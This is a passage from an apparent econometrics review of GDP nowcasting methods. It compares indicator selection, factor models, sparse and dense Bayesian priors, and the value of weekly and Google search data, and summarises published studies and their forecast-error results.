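The last step in these methods need not be an ordinary regression. In *Nowcasting World Trade with Machine Learning*, Chinn, Meunier and Stumpner (2023) used least angle regression to choose 60 of about 600 series, condensed them into a few principal components, and fed these to a macroeconomic random forest. This type of forest is a linear regression in which an ensemble of decision trees determines how the coefficients change over time. They predicted yearly growth in the volume of world trade, for which official figures come out about eight weeks after the month ends. The candidate series included shipping costs, port traffic, business surveys and commodity prices.

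They scored predictions for January 2012 to April 2022 and measured the value of each step by leaving it out:

- Choosing 60 series first lowered the RMSE by 10% to 15% on average, and by up to 40% at some horizons.
- Condensing those 60 into factors, instead of feeding them to the machine learning methods directly, brought another 10% to 15% on average.
- Replacing least squares with the random forest in the last step brought 15% to 20%.

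Using all three steps gave an average RMSE 26% lower than a least-squares regression on principal components from the full set. It also beat an elastic net that selected indicators and predicted in a single step, and a dynamic factor model of the same 60 series.

The separate gains from selecting series and condensing them into factors bear on both sides of the dispute over sparse and dense models. Selection helped even the decision-tree methods, which supposedly cope with irrelevant inputs, so some series in the full panel were making predictions worse. Condensing the 60 selected series helped further, so 60 were still too many for the sample. The selected series included Danish car registrations and Japanese steel production, which few economists would have chosen by hand. Chinn and colleagues explain that each such series adds information the other 59 lack. These series may also have predicted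 well in the sample by chance, which is the main worry about all these methods.

### Using the target twice

A targeted forecast uses the target twice, first to choose or weight the series and then to estimate the final regression. Critics object that the regression cannot reveal mistakes made in the first step, because both steps use the same quarters. Suppose a forecaster has 100 useless indicators and 80 quarters of data, and keeps the ten indicators most correlated with GDP growth. By chance alone, their correlations will average about 0.23 in absolute value. If the forecaster flips the sign of the negatively correlated ones and averages all ten, the result will have a correlation of about 0.6 with past GDP growth and none with future growth. The final regression will then give this worthless average a large and seemingly significant coefficient.

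Rünstler measured the effect in simulations with 100 series, one factor and 180 months. He selected series in the first 90 months and then predicted the last 90. The table shows the RMSE in each half for series with moderately varied loadings.

| Correlation among the series' errors | Half of the sample | All 100 series | Chosen by prediction weights | Chosen by least angle regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
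| 0 | First | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 0 | Second | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | First | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | Second | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | First | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | Second | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

When the errors were independent, least angle regression seemed to cut the RMSE by 11%, but on new data it did slightly worse than using every series. The apparent results from prediction weights were a far more reliable guide to performance on new data, because estimating the weights imposes the factor structure on all the series and leaves only one coefficient to fit to the target.

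The same thing happened with real GDP. For Germany, least angle regression improved forecasts in the years used for selection, then made them worse both before and after the financial crisis. For France, it produced large gains in the selection years, then losses before the crisis and gains again after it. The gains held up only for the euro area.

Bai and Ng's results give similar reason for caution. Most of their gains outside inflation came from the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1990s, the squared error of year-ahead forecasts of industrial production was 6% above the autoregression's with factors from all 132 series and 42% above with factors from the 30 targeted series. For employment, it was 5% below the autoregression's with the full panel and 15% above with the targeted one. Targeting did worse because it had fitted the factors to relationships that no longer held.

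Partial least squares relies on the target even more. It weights every series by its covariance with the target, so chance correlations enter the factor. In Hounyo and Li's tests, it was 6% to 12% worse than an autoregression for GDP growth and 9% to 35% worse for inflation.

Defenders of targeting reply that an out-of-sample test accounts for the overfitting if the forecaster reselects the series at each date using only past data. Bai and Ng did this, as did Chinn and colleagues, and both still found gains. Chinn and colleagues note that researchers usually select the series once, on the full sample, so the selection uses data from after the forecast date.

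Their second reply is that condensing the series into factors limits the harm from choosing the wrong ones. In Rünstler's simulations with an error correlation of 0.3, least angle regression found fewer than half of the most informative series, while the prediction weights found four-fifths. But its RMSE on new data was 0.76, only slightly above the 0.74 from the weights and well below the 0.82 from the full panel. The final regression does not use the coefficients from the selection stage, and a series selected by luck is only one of several being averaged.

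Neither reply covers the choices researchers make themselves. Chinn and colleagues chose least angle regression and 60 series because these did best over the same months they used to score the full method. Bai and Ng reported results for three thresholds and three penalties, and the best choice varied with the horizon and the decade, so someone forecasting in 1990 would not have known which to pick.

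Rünstler's simulations also suggest that including more factors can give much of the benefit of selection without dropping any series. In the designs where selection had helped most, the correlated errors of the series behaved like a second factor. When he used a criterion to choose the number of factors, it usually included this second one in those designs. The full panel then predicted as well as the selected series had with one factor, which means selection had been making up for the missing factor.

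## Whether the useful signal is spread thinly or held by a few series

Selecting indicators is useful when a few of them contain nearly all the information about the target, and condensing them into factors is useful when many contain a little each. Fitting a lasso or a factor model cannot show which case applies, because the lasso assumes the first and the factor model assumes the second.

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity*, designed a test that does not assume in advance whether the useful signal is spread across many series or held by a few. The debate takes its name from the paper's subtitle.

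### A prior that allows either answer

The test is a Bayesian regression on predictors rescaled to variance 1. Before seeing the data, the researchers assume that each coefficient is

- exactly zero with probability 1 − q
- a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²γ² with probability q.

Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior. The spike is the chance of an exact zero, and the slab is the normal distribution. The parameter q is the expected share of predictors with nonzero coefficients, and γ² controls the typical size of those coefficients relative to the noise variance σ². A small γ² pulls coefficients toward zero. When q = 1, the model is a ridge regression.

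Most earlier users of such priors fixed q and γ² in advance, but Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri estimate both. If the slab could not shrink coefficients, the model could limit overfitting only by excluding predictors, so the estimates would look sparse almost regardless of whether the true model was.

The researchers start by treating every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They do the same for

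R² = qkγ²/(qkγ² + 1),

where k is the number of candidate predictors and R² is roughly the share of the target's variance that they explain. Suppose there are 100 candidates and R² is one half, so that qkγ² = 1. If q is 0.05, about five predictors matter, γ² is 0.2, and a typical coefficient is about 0.45σ. If q is 1, all 100 matter, γ² is 0.01, and a typical coefficient is 0.1σ. The total signal is the same in both cases.

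With 80 quarters of data and uncorrelated predictors, the sparse version shrinks a least-squares coefficient of 0.20σ to 0.19σ if it includes the predictor. The dense version includes every predictor and shrinks the same coefficient to 0.09σ.

Bayes' rule then shifts probability toward the values of q and γ² that fit the data best. Because the prior on q is uniform, the posterior probability of a given model size is proportional to how well models of that size would have predicted each observation from the earlier ones.

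### Six datasets

Giannone and colleagues applied the test to six datasets that economists had often used. The last column of the table shows the most likely values of q.

| Target | Candidate predictors | Observations | Most likely q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 economic indicators | 659 months | About 0.23 |
| Long-run growth of countries | 60 characteristics | 90 countries | Near 1 |
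| Return on US shares above Treasury bills | 16 indicators | 68 years | Near 1, but almost any value fits |
| Returns on individual US shares | 144 indicators of firm characteristics | 1.4 million firm-months | Between the extremes |
| Change in murder rates in US states | 284 controls | 576 state-years | Near 0 |
| Court rulings on government seizure of property | 138 characteristics of judges | 312 court-years | Near 1 |

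Only the murder data clearly favored a sparse model. For that data, the simulation that explores the possible models included the square of income 65% of the time, the next most common predictor about 10% of the time, and the others much more rarely.

The industrial production application is the closest to nowcasting. It uses a later version of the US panel from the early factor studies. A q of 0.23 implies about 30 relevant predictors out of 130, but the researchers could not tell which 30. No predictor was consistently excluded, and many appeared in some of the likely models but not others. Giannone and colleagues attribute this partly to collinearity, since many of the series carry similar information.

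In most of the datasets, q and γ² also moved in opposite directions. The likely models included either many predictors with strongly shrunken coefficients or a few with little shrinkage. Ruling out shrinkage therefore leads to small models, even if a large model with shrinkage would predict better. When Giannone and colleagues looked only at models with a very low q, some predictors began to stand out, so requiring a short list makes the choice of predictors look more definite than the data warrant.

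### Can the test recognize a sparse world?

Giannone and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew how many predictors mattered. Each dataset had 100 predictors and 200 observations. Neighboring predictors had a correlation of 0.75, and predictors further apart were less correlated. Either 5, 10 or all 100 predictors mattered, and together they explained 5%, 25% or 50% of the target's variance. The researchers simulated each of the nine combinations 100 times.

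When the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the variance, the most likely q was usually close to the true share. When they explained only 5%, it was usually near zero, even if all 100 predictors mattered. The test is therefore biased toward sparsity when the signal is weak, which strengthens the evidence for dense models in the real data. The lasso did worse, estimating the number of relevant predictors reasonably accurately only when few of them mattered and the signal was strong. When all 100 mattered, it selected far too few, because the penalty sets small coefficients to zero.

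The results held up when the researchers gave the errors fat tails and unequal variances, and when the true coefficients did not follow a normal distribution. The method can go wrong when a few relevant predictors are highly correlated with a large group of irrelevant ones that are not very correlated with each other. A combination of the irrelevant predictors can then stand in for the relevant ones, making the estimates look dense. Economic panels may contain such groups. Giannone and colleagues doubt that the dense result is a mistake in that case, because the dense and sparse models make much the same predictions.

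### Forecasts from small and large models

Forecasters care more about accuracy on new data than about the true number of non-zero coefficients. For industrial production, Giannone and colleagues estimated the model on data from the 1960s and predicted each month of 1970. They then added a year of data and predicted the next year, 45 times in all. For growth across countries, they estimated the model on a random half of the countries and predicted the other half, 100 times.

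The main forecast averaged over all the models, weighted by their probability. Forecasts that used only models with at most five or ten predictors were generally less accurate in every dataset except the murder data. Using only the most likely of these small models usually reduced accuracy further. Several versions of the lasso and three other selection methods beat the full average only occasionally, and by small margins. This suggests that relying on a single set of predictors reduces accuracy beyond the loss from using few predictors.

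For industrial production, the full average had a mean squared error 25% higher than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. The gap was 45% for the court rulings and 5% for the murder data. But the best model was chosen by its score on the test data, so part of its lead is luck, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which model to use.

The case against sparsity is weaker for GDP nowcasts than for these datasets as a whole. None of the six targets current-quarter GDP growth, and the industrial production data have 659 monthly observations, compared with 80 quarters for GDP. The 68 years of stock returns are closer to a nowcaster's sample size, but they barely changed the starting assumption about q. A nowcaster who ran the test on GDP alone would probably learn little more.

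### How much of the answer comes from the prior

The slab's normal shape is an assumption, and Fava and Lopes (2020) argue in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* that it tilts the result toward dense models. They re-estimated the model on five of the six datasets, leaving out the individual share returns.

Their argument depends on how little a zero coefficient differs from a tiny one. Suppose a predictor has a prior inclusion probability of 50%, is uncorrelated with the other predictors, and has a least-squares coefficient of exactly zero over 80 quarters. The data are then 1/√(1 + 80γ²) times as likely under the slab as under a zero coefficient. With γ² = 0.2, this ratio is 0.24 and the inclusion probability falls to 20%. With a narrower slab, γ² = 0.01, the ratio is 0.75 and the probability falls only to 43%, so a predictor with no apparent relation to the target stays in nearly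 half of the models.

Fava and Lopes found this pattern in the real data. In the model of share returns above Treasury bills, two of the 16 predictors had inclusion probabilities of 46% and 44%, but their coefficients clustered around zero and were positive about as often as negative.

They then added two columns of random numbers to each dataset and estimated the model again. The table shows how often the model included these columns.

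| Target | First random column | Second random column |
|---|---|---|
| Murder rates | 2% | 4% |
| Industrial production | 12% | 21% |
| Court rulings | 20% | 19% |
| Growth across countries | 56% | 55% |
| Share returns above Treasury bills | 71% | 48% |

In the two smallest samples, the model did not reliably separate the random columns from the real predictors. One of the random columns was the third most frequently included of the 18 predictors of share returns. Fava and Lopes drew only one pair of random columns per dataset, so the exact figures depend on chance. The random columns were included fairly rarely in the industrial production data, which have the longest time series, so the evidence for about 30 relevant predictors in that dataset is more convincing.

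Fava and Lopes also replaced the normal slab with a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. Its fatter tails allow a few large coefficients without raising the typical size of the rest. With this prior, only 7 of the 130 predictors for industrial production had an inclusion probability above one half. For the court rulings, the number fell from 106 to 30 out of 138. In the murder data, one predictor still dominated.

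Neither slab did well when the signal was faint. Fava and Lopes simulated 68 observations on 16 predictors, three of which affected the target. When these three explained about 46% of the target's variance, the model usually picked them out. At about 28%, it began to miss the third and include irrelevant ones. At about 9%, one irrelevant predictor looked almost as important as the two strongest relevant ones.

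These experiments show that the number of relevant predictors depends on the shape of the slab, but Fava and Lopes did not test whether the sparser version of the model forecasts better. A coefficient of zero and one of 0.001 give almost the same forecast, so the number of predictors can change a lot with little effect on the forecasts. Fava and Lopes say they do not contradict the earlier paper's conclusion, and they agree that economists should not assume sparsity.

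### An answer that changes with the period

Gruber and Kastner (2023), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, compared forecasts made with sparse and dense priors, using 21 quarterly US series from late 1959 to early 2020. A vector autoregression, or VAR, predicts each of several series from recent values of all of them. With four lags, each of the 21 equations has 84 coefficients, so the system has 1,764, not counting intercepts.

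Priors can be ranked on a scale from 0, when all coefficients are the same size, to 1, when only one differs from zero. Draws from the Minnesota prior, a standard dense choice for VARs, score 0.21 on average. Draws from the horseshoe, a prior that pushes most coefficients toward zero but leaves a few large, score 0.89.

The priors kept the same ranking in the estimates. In models with two lags, the coefficients on other series' past values scored about 0.6 with the Minnesota prior and above 0.8 with the horseshoe. Gruber and Kastner therefore consider it misleading to draw general conclusions about sparsity mainly from estimated coefficients, and they compare forecasts instead.

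The next table gives forecast scores for models with four lags. Each score is the log probability density that the model assigned to the actual outcome, summed over the test quarters and measured relative to a standard Minnesota model. Higher scores are better. The two columns use different priors for how the errors of different series move together within a quarter.

| Prior on the coefficients | Sparse prior on the links between errors | Loose prior on the links between errors |
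|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, with shrinkage estimated from the data | 18 | −50 |
| Horseshoe, one overall level of shrinkage | −39 | −98 |
| Horseshoe, separate levels for a series' own lags and other series' lags | 54 | −17 |
| A relative of the spike-and-slab prior | −55 | −117 |

Whether the prior on the coefficients was sparse or dense mattered less than which version of the horseshoe, a sparse prior, was used and which prior was put on the errors. The best sparse prior beat the best dense one by 36 points, but two versions of the horseshoe differed by 94, and changing the prior on the errors worsened every model's result by about 60 to 70.

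The grouped horseshoe did best because it can shrink some groups of coefficients more than others. A series' own first lag matters in nearly every equation, while the lags of other series seldom do, so a single level of shrinkage tends to shrink the own lags too much or the other lags too little.

The ranking also changed over time. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, only the grouped horseshoe was about as accurate as the dense prior. After the crisis, the sparse priors were more accurate. Gruber and Kastner averaged the models with weights based on recent accuracy, and this average was practically never worse than any single model. The weights depended on which series were scored. One sparse prior got almost no weight when the score covered all 21 series, but after 2010 it got the largest weight when the score covered only GDP, consumer prices and the federal funds rate.

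They conclude that the answer depends on the data, how the forecaster transforms them, the number of predictors, and the measure of accuracy. Their simulations suggest an adaptive sparse prior as a default for forecasters who don't know whether the signal is sparse or dense, at least when they have fifty years of quarterly data. With that much data (200 periods), the grouped horseshoe's estimation error was 57% smaller than the dense prior's when the truth was sparse, but only 5% larger when the truth was dense.

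### Sparse in terms of what?

The number of relevant predictors also depends on whether the forecaster uses the original series or their principal components. Suppose that one common factor with variance 1 drives GDP growth, and that each of 100 series equals this factor plus independent noise with variance 4. The best estimate of the factor gives each series a weight of 1/104, or about 0.01. A regression on the original series is therefore dense, with 100 small, equal coefficients, while a regression on the principal components is sparse because only the first component matters.

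How much a forecaster loses by using only a few series in this situation depends on the noise. The table shows the share of the factor's variance that an ideal forecaster could recover from a given number of series.

| Series used | Noise variance 4 | Noise variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 56% | 95% |
| 20 | 83% | 99% |
| 100 | 96% | 99.8% |

Five series do nearly as well as 100 when the indicators are clean, even though all 100 matter equally, but they miss almost half of the factor when the indicators are noisy. A good forecast from a short list is therefore poor evidence that the other series contain no information.

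Giannone and colleagues point out that any model can be made sparse after the fact by combining its predictors. For example, regressing the target on the fitted values of any regression takes only one coefficient. So asking whether a model is sparse makes sense only for predictors defined before looking at the target. They tested sparsity among the original series because lasso users assume it there, and because economists are tempted to interpret models with a few familiar series.

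Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2025), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measured how much these definitions matter in regressions that estimate the effect of one variable while controlling for many others. Rewriting the controls in an equivalent form, for instance by changing the baseline category of a variable, leaves least-squares estimates of that effect unchanged. But it changes estimates from the lasso and similar methods, because they penalize the coefficients, which depend on the form.

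One of their three applications uses the same source of crime data as the one sparse case in the six datasets. Economists had used it to estimate the effect of abortion rates on crime. Some of the controls were redundant, and there are about three trillion ways to drop the redundant columns. Depending on which were dropped, the estimated effect on violent crime ranged from −0.109 to −0.216, with standard errors of about 0.1. Few papers report where the controls were centered before they were squared and multiplied together, but changing that point moved the estimate from −0.239 to +0.107.

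Kolesár and colleagues also directly tested sparsity, the assumption that a few controls are enough. If it holds, the lasso's errors should be only slightly larger than those of a regression on all the controls. A second test checks whether the lasso and least squares give similar estimates of the effect. At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in the three applications.

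For murder rates, the test did not reject sparsity in the regression that predicts the outcome, which agrees with the spike-and-slab result. It did reject sparsity in the regression of the abortion rate on the same controls. Forecasting requires only the first regression to be sparse, but estimating the effect of abortion requires both to be, because omitting a control related to both variables biases the estimate.

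That difference limits how far the paper's findings apply to nowcasting. A nowcaster has no single effect to protect from bias, and different lists of indicators often give similar predictions. The paper's main advice is to use least squares unless the number of controls is close to the number of observations. This also does not help someone with 100 indicators and 80 quarters, a case where Kolesár and colleagues agree that some restriction is necessary.

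The relationships that the lasso selects can depend on the form in which the data enter the panel. Suppose GDP growth responds to the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates with a coefficient of 0.3. If the panel contains the gap itself, the lasso penalty on this relationship is 0.3λ. If it contains the two rates instead, the same predictions require coefficients of 0.3 and −0.3, and the penalty is 0.6λ. The lasso may therefore keep the relationship in one panel and drop it in the other. Forecasters make many choices of this kind, such as whether to use monthly changes or quarterly averages.

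Kolesár and colleagues proved that a model that is sparse in one set of coordinates will almost never remain approximately sparse if the predictors are rotated at random. With p predictors, the chance is of the order of p^(−p/4), which is less than 1 in 10²¹ for 50 predictors. Forecasters don't rotate their panels at random, but the result means that those who rely on sparsity need a reason to expect it in the series that statistical agencies publish. Principal components and ridge regression give the same forecasts after any rotation, though rescaling the series changes their forecasts.

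### Factors plus a few individual series

A forecaster does not have to choose one set of coordinates. The factor-augmented MIDAS regression of Beyhum and Striaukas includes both the common factors and the individual series:

yₜ = ρ₀ + ρ₁yₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ′α + xₜ′β + fₜ′φ + error, with xₜ = Bfₜ + uₜ.

Here z holds weekly financial series, x monthly economic series and f the factors behind the monthly series. B holds the loadings, and u the movements peculiar to each series. Most of the entries in α and β are zero. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

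xₜ′β + fₜ′φ = uₜ′β + fₜ′(φ + B′β).

The coefficients in β therefore measure how GDP responds to movements specific to each series, which pure factor models assume are irrelevant. This model can include the output lost in a carmaker's strike in its GDP estimate if car production is one of the few series with a non-zero coefficient.

Estimation takes three steps:

1. Replace the lags of each weekly or monthly series with four polynomial-weighted sums.
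2. Extract principal components from the weighted monthly series, choosing their number by how sharply the eigenvalues fall. The weekly financial series stay out of this step, because researchers seldom assume that such series share a factor structure.
3. Regress the target on its own lags, all the weighted series and the components. The sparse-group lasso penalty applies to everything except the components, and cross-validation over five consecutive blocks of time sets its strength.

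Setting φ to zero gives the ordinary sparse-group lasso, and setting all the other coefficients to zero gives a factor regression. Beyhum and Striaukas compared the full model with these two special cases in simulations with 30 weekly and 130 monthly series. One factor drove the monthly series, and the target depended on that factor and on two weekly and two monthly series. The table gives the mean squared errors.

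| Quarters of data | Distribution of the shocks | Factors only | Individual series only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Normal | 1.50 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| 100 | Normal | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 200 | Normal | 1.40 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 50 | Fat-tailed | 3.25 | 2.23 | 1.95 |
| 100 | Fat-tailed | 2.54 | 2.00 | 1.53 |
| 200 | Fat-tailed | 2.47 | 1.68 | 1.11 |

The combined model was bound to predict best with enough data, because the simulated economy had exactly its form. The effect of sample size is therefore more informative than the ranking. Adding the factors to the sparse model cut its error by 35% with 200 quarters of normal shocks, but by only 14% with 50 quarters. The regression on factors alone hardly improved with more data because it left out the four individual series.

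They then nowcast US GDP growth with 76 monthly and 36 weekly series, using the data as they stood at each date and taking the advance estimate as the target. They estimated the models on 1984 to 2007, made their first nowcast for the start of 2008, and then added a quarter at a time. For each quarter, they made nowcasts two months before its end, one month before, and at its end.

Adding factors to the sparse-group lasso did not significantly improve its predictions in stable periods. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the combined model was clearly more accurate than either the sparse regression or the factor regression alone. A version that predicts the probability of a recession gave similar results. Beyhum and Striaukas conclude that recessions come from a mix of common shocks and shocks to individual series.

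This fits the idea that a crisis moves nearly all series at once, so a factor measures it better than any short list of them. But most of the evidence comes from one extreme episode, which alone can determine the result of a comparison. The 2007–08 crisis also seems to have had the opposite effect in the VARs, where sparse priors did better afterwards. The two studies differ in targets, models and data, so neither refutes the other.

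There is also some evidence for the sparse part. In separate work, Beyhum and Striaukas developed a test of whether any individual series still helps to predict the target once the factors are in the regression. They applied it to the monthly US database that also supplied the industrial production data for the spike-and-slab test. The sparse part was statistically significant for most series in the database. That contradicts the strict factor model, though a significant coefficient can be too small, or too hard to estimate, to improve a forecast.

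*Factor-Augmented Machine Learning Panel Regressions* (Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues, July 2026) extends the approach to data on many countries or firms at once. Common shocks affect all of them in the same quarter, so their errors are correlated and pooling adds less information than the number of observations suggests. The factors absorb these shocks, and the individual series explain part of what is left.

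The paper proves that, for N units over T periods, the squared prediction error shrinks in proportion to

[m log(eK/m) + s log(ed/s)]/(NT).

K is the number of indicators, m the number that matter, s the number of non-zero coefficients, and d the total number of coefficients on m indicators. With 100 indicators of four coefficients each, of which five indicators and ten coefficients matter, the expression in square brackets is about 37. Dividing it by 80 quarters for one country gives 0.46, and dividing it by 1,600 country-quarters for 20 countries gives 0.02. These rates show how much a nowcaster could gain from pooling countries, though they do not forecast the error itself.

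The proof assumes that every unit has the same coefficients and that the errors left after removing the factors are independent and rarely extreme. Quarterly GDP in 2020 violated the last condition in most countries. The results are theoretical, and the paper does not test the method on actual nowcasts.

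## What weekly, daily and search data have added and taken away

Most of the tests so far relied mainly on monthly series. Weekly, daily and search data are noisier and need more coefficients, but they come out sooner. Jardet and Meunier (2020), in *Nowcasting World GDP Growth with High-Frequency Data*, give the example of a forecast made around 10 May, when first-quarter GDP is not out yet and monthly series generally end in March, but weekly series run to the week before.

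In a dynamic factor model, a weekly series helps most before the monthly data come out. Suppose the estimate of the common factor has an error variance of 1 at the start of the quarter. A weekly series with a noise variance of 4 lowers it to 0.80, a reduction of 20%. A monthly series with a noise variance of 0.25 would lower it to 0.20 by itself and to 0.19 together with the weekly series, so once the monthly series is out, the weekly one removes only about 5% of the remaining variance. In a crisis, last quarter is a poor guide to this one, so the starting variance is larger. If it is 10, the weekly series removes 71% of it.

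This calculation treats the weights as known. A forecaster who has to estimate them should expect high-frequency data to help early in the quarter and in crises, and to make predictions slightly worse at other times. Few researchers have tested this directly. *Short-Term Forecasting of Slovak GDP Based on High-Frequency Data* (Lörinc, 2025) cites a review in which 47 nowcasting studies, about a quarter of those covered, used data more frequent than monthly. Many of the 47 averaged the weekly or daily figures into monthly ones.

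### Crises and calm quarters

Jardet and Meunier tested nowcasts of world GDP growth over 61 quarters, from the first quarter of 2005 to the first quarter of 2020. From about 500 monthly and 250 weekly candidates, they kept 151 monthly and 39 weekly series for 17 countries that produce 68% of world GDP. The weekly series include share prices, exchange rates, commodity prices, US claims for unemployment benefits, fuel use and steel output. They extracted factors separately from the monthly and weekly series and used them in a MIDAS regression, which they re-estimated each quarter using only earlier quarters.

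The table gives the RMSE in percentage points of quarterly growth. The forecaster makes each nowcast about two weeks after the month in question ends.

| Quarters tested | Month of the quarter | Monthly factor only | Monthly factor and two weekly factors | Autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis (2008–09 and 2020) | First | 1.46 | 1.54 | 1.71 |
| | Second | 1.32 | 1.01 | 1.55 |
| | Third | 1.13 | 0.80 | 1.55 |
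| Other | First | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| | Second | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| | Third | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

In crises, the weekly factors lowered the RMSE by 24% in the second month and 29% in the third. In other quarters they raised it by 10% to 13%, which Jardet and Meunier describe as similar performance. Estimation error probably explains much of this increase. The model with weekly factors has nine slope coefficients, compared with three in the monthly model, and the average estimation sample was 55 quarters. By the least-squares formula, six extra coefficients raise the RMSE by about 6%. By the second month, a simple autoregression was as good as any of these models in non-crisis quarters.

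The published errors imply that only eight of the 61 quarters counted as crises. Those eight account for about 84% of the monthly model's total squared error in the third month, so they largely determine the result for the full period. Only one of the quarters was affected by the pandemic. Jardet and Meunier also chose the series by their correlation with world growth from 1998 to 2019, a period that includes nearly all the test quarters, so the factor models probably look better than they would have in real time.

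The way the weekly series entered the model mattered a great deal. The next table gives the RMSE over all 61 quarters.

| Treatment of the weekly series | First month | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Averaged into months and added to the monthly panel | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| One weekly factor | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Two weekly factors, one financial and one for the real economy | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

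When 39 weekly series share a panel with 151 monthly series, the monthly series dominate the factor and the weekly series have little influence on it. If the weekly series have their own factors, the regression estimates separate coefficients for those factors and can give them a large weight.

Cristea (2020), in *Can Alternative Data Improve the Accuracy of Dynamic Factor Model Nowcasts?*, found a similar pattern for the euro area. Cristea added electricity use, Google searches and truck mileage on German toll roads to the standard dynamic factor model. The new model also had separate factors for surveys, labor markets, financial markets, real-time indicators and supply. It detected the downturn in the first quarter of 2020 and correctly pointed to a deeper one in the second. Over the whole test it had a lower RMSE than the standard model and predicted the direction of growth more often,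 but the gains were modest once Cristea left out the lockdown quarters. Cristea also changed the factor structure, the survey series and the measure of credit, so the new data explain only part of the gains, which Cristea attributes to the data and the factor structure together.

Lörinc's test on Slovakia had the opposite result. It used a dynamic factor model with one common factor to nowcast annual GDP growth in the 17 quarters from early 2020 to early 2024. One version used 17 monthly and quarterly series, and another added ten weekly series, including flights, electricity use, road tolls and cash-register sales.

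| Model | RMSE (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Monthly and quarterly series | 3.30 |
| The same, with ten weekly series | 4.20 |
| The same, with five of the weekly series averaged into months | 3.03 |
| Autoregression | 4.12 |

Adding the weekly series raised the RMSE by 27% and left the model slightly less accurate than an autoregression. The weekly model tracked the calmer quarters fairly well but missed both the collapse of 2020 and the rebound of 2021, when high-frequency data should have helped most. A likely reason is that a weekly series supplies about 13 observations a quarter and a monthly series only three, so ten noisy weekly series can pull the model's single factor away from GDP.

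Lörinc then averaged the weekly series into months and dropped the five with the weakest correlation with GDP. This produced the best model, with an RMSE 8% below that of the version without weekly data. The improvement is doubtful, though, because the selection used information from the test period. The cash-register series began in February 2020, so its correlation of 0.70 with GDP can only come from the quarters Lörinc was nowcasting. The selection also kept the OECD's Google tracker, which is itself an estimate of GDP growth and had a correlation of 0.99 with GDP.

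Averaging weekly data into months was fairly safe and brought small gains in both the world and the Slovak tests. The large gains in crises came from separate weekly factors, and the evidence for those gains comes mainly from Jardet and Meunier's eight quarters. Jardet and Meunier also mention that INSEE, the French statistical institute, found no significant gain from high-frequency data in 2020.

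### Search data and the cost of detail

Google publishes data on how often people search for topics in categories such as "Finance" and "Travel" and in narrower subcategories. Bantis, Clements and Urquhart (2023), in *Forecasting GDP growth rates in the United States and Brazil*, used monthly search data and the two-stage dynamic factor model of Giannone, Reichlin and Small to test how much of this detail to include. They started with 115 economic indicators for the United States and 96 for Brazil, then added Google's 25 main categories, and then its 272 subcategories as well. The test covered 21 quarters, from the second quarter of 2014 to the second quarter of 2019.

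Bantis and colleagues ran each model on all the series and on subsets chosen by the lasso, the elastic net and similar methods. The table gives the RMSE relative to an autoregression, averaged over the three monthly nowcasts of each quarter.

| Country and selection method | Economic indicators only | With 25 Google categories | With the 272 subcategories too |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, every series | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
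| United States, elastic net | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Brazil, every series | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Brazil, elastic net | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

In the United States, the broad categories lowered the error by 6% without selection, and the subcategories canceled most of the gain. In Brazil, without selection, the subcategories turned a model that was 22% better than the autoregression into one that was 25% worse.

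With all the subcategories included, Google series make up 72% of the US panel and 76% of the Brazilian one, so the factors increasingly describe what people search for, which is the oversampling problem. The elastic net recovered all the lost accuracy in Brazil and a little more, so some of the subcategories must have been useful, although Bantis and colleagues suggest that they mostly repeat information in the main categories. Schiavoni and colleagues found something similar for Dutch unemployment, where a factor from all the search series did not help but one from a chosen subset did.

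The gain from the main categories is small for a test of 21 quarters, and Bantis and colleagues warn that their significance tests rest on few forecast errors. The best selection method also varied by country and by month, so a forecaster could not have known in advance which to use.

Search data may also repeat information already in official surveys. Bantis and colleagues cite a study of German GDP by Thomas Götz and Thomas Knetsch, who found that search data worked better as a replacement for surveys than as an addition to them.

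### Pre-selection followed by ridge regression

Laurent Ferrara and Anna Simoni designed a method to extract only the search series that add to the official data. Ferrara and Simoni (2020), in *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, used weekly search data with 296 categories per country. For the euro area they combined six countries, which gave 1,776 series. They set these against just two official indicators: industrial production and an index of opinion surveys. The method has these steps:

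1. For each search series in turn, regress GDP growth on a constant, the two official indicators and that one series.
2. Keep the series whose t-statistic, ignoring its sign, exceeds a threshold.
3. Run a ridge regression of GDP growth on the official indicators and all the search series that remain.
4. Set the ridge penalty by generalized cross-validation, a formula that adjusts the in-sample error for the model's flexibility.

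Controlling for the official indicators in step 1 removes series that only repeat them. Bai and Ng's targeting rule works the same way, but controls for the target's own past values. The ridge regression in step 3 assumes that each remaining series matters a little, so the method is sparse in step 1 and dense in step 3.

Ferrara and Simoni recommend a strict threshold that lets through 1% or 0.5% of useless series. Even at 1%, about 18 useless series in a panel of 1,776 would pass by chance. In their simulations with 100 observations, they increased the panel from 150 to 200 series and the number of relevant ones from 105 to 110. With a threshold that lets through 20% of useless series, the in-sample error fell by 22% and the out-of-sample error rose by 14%. With the 0.5% threshold, the out-of-sample error rose by only 1%.

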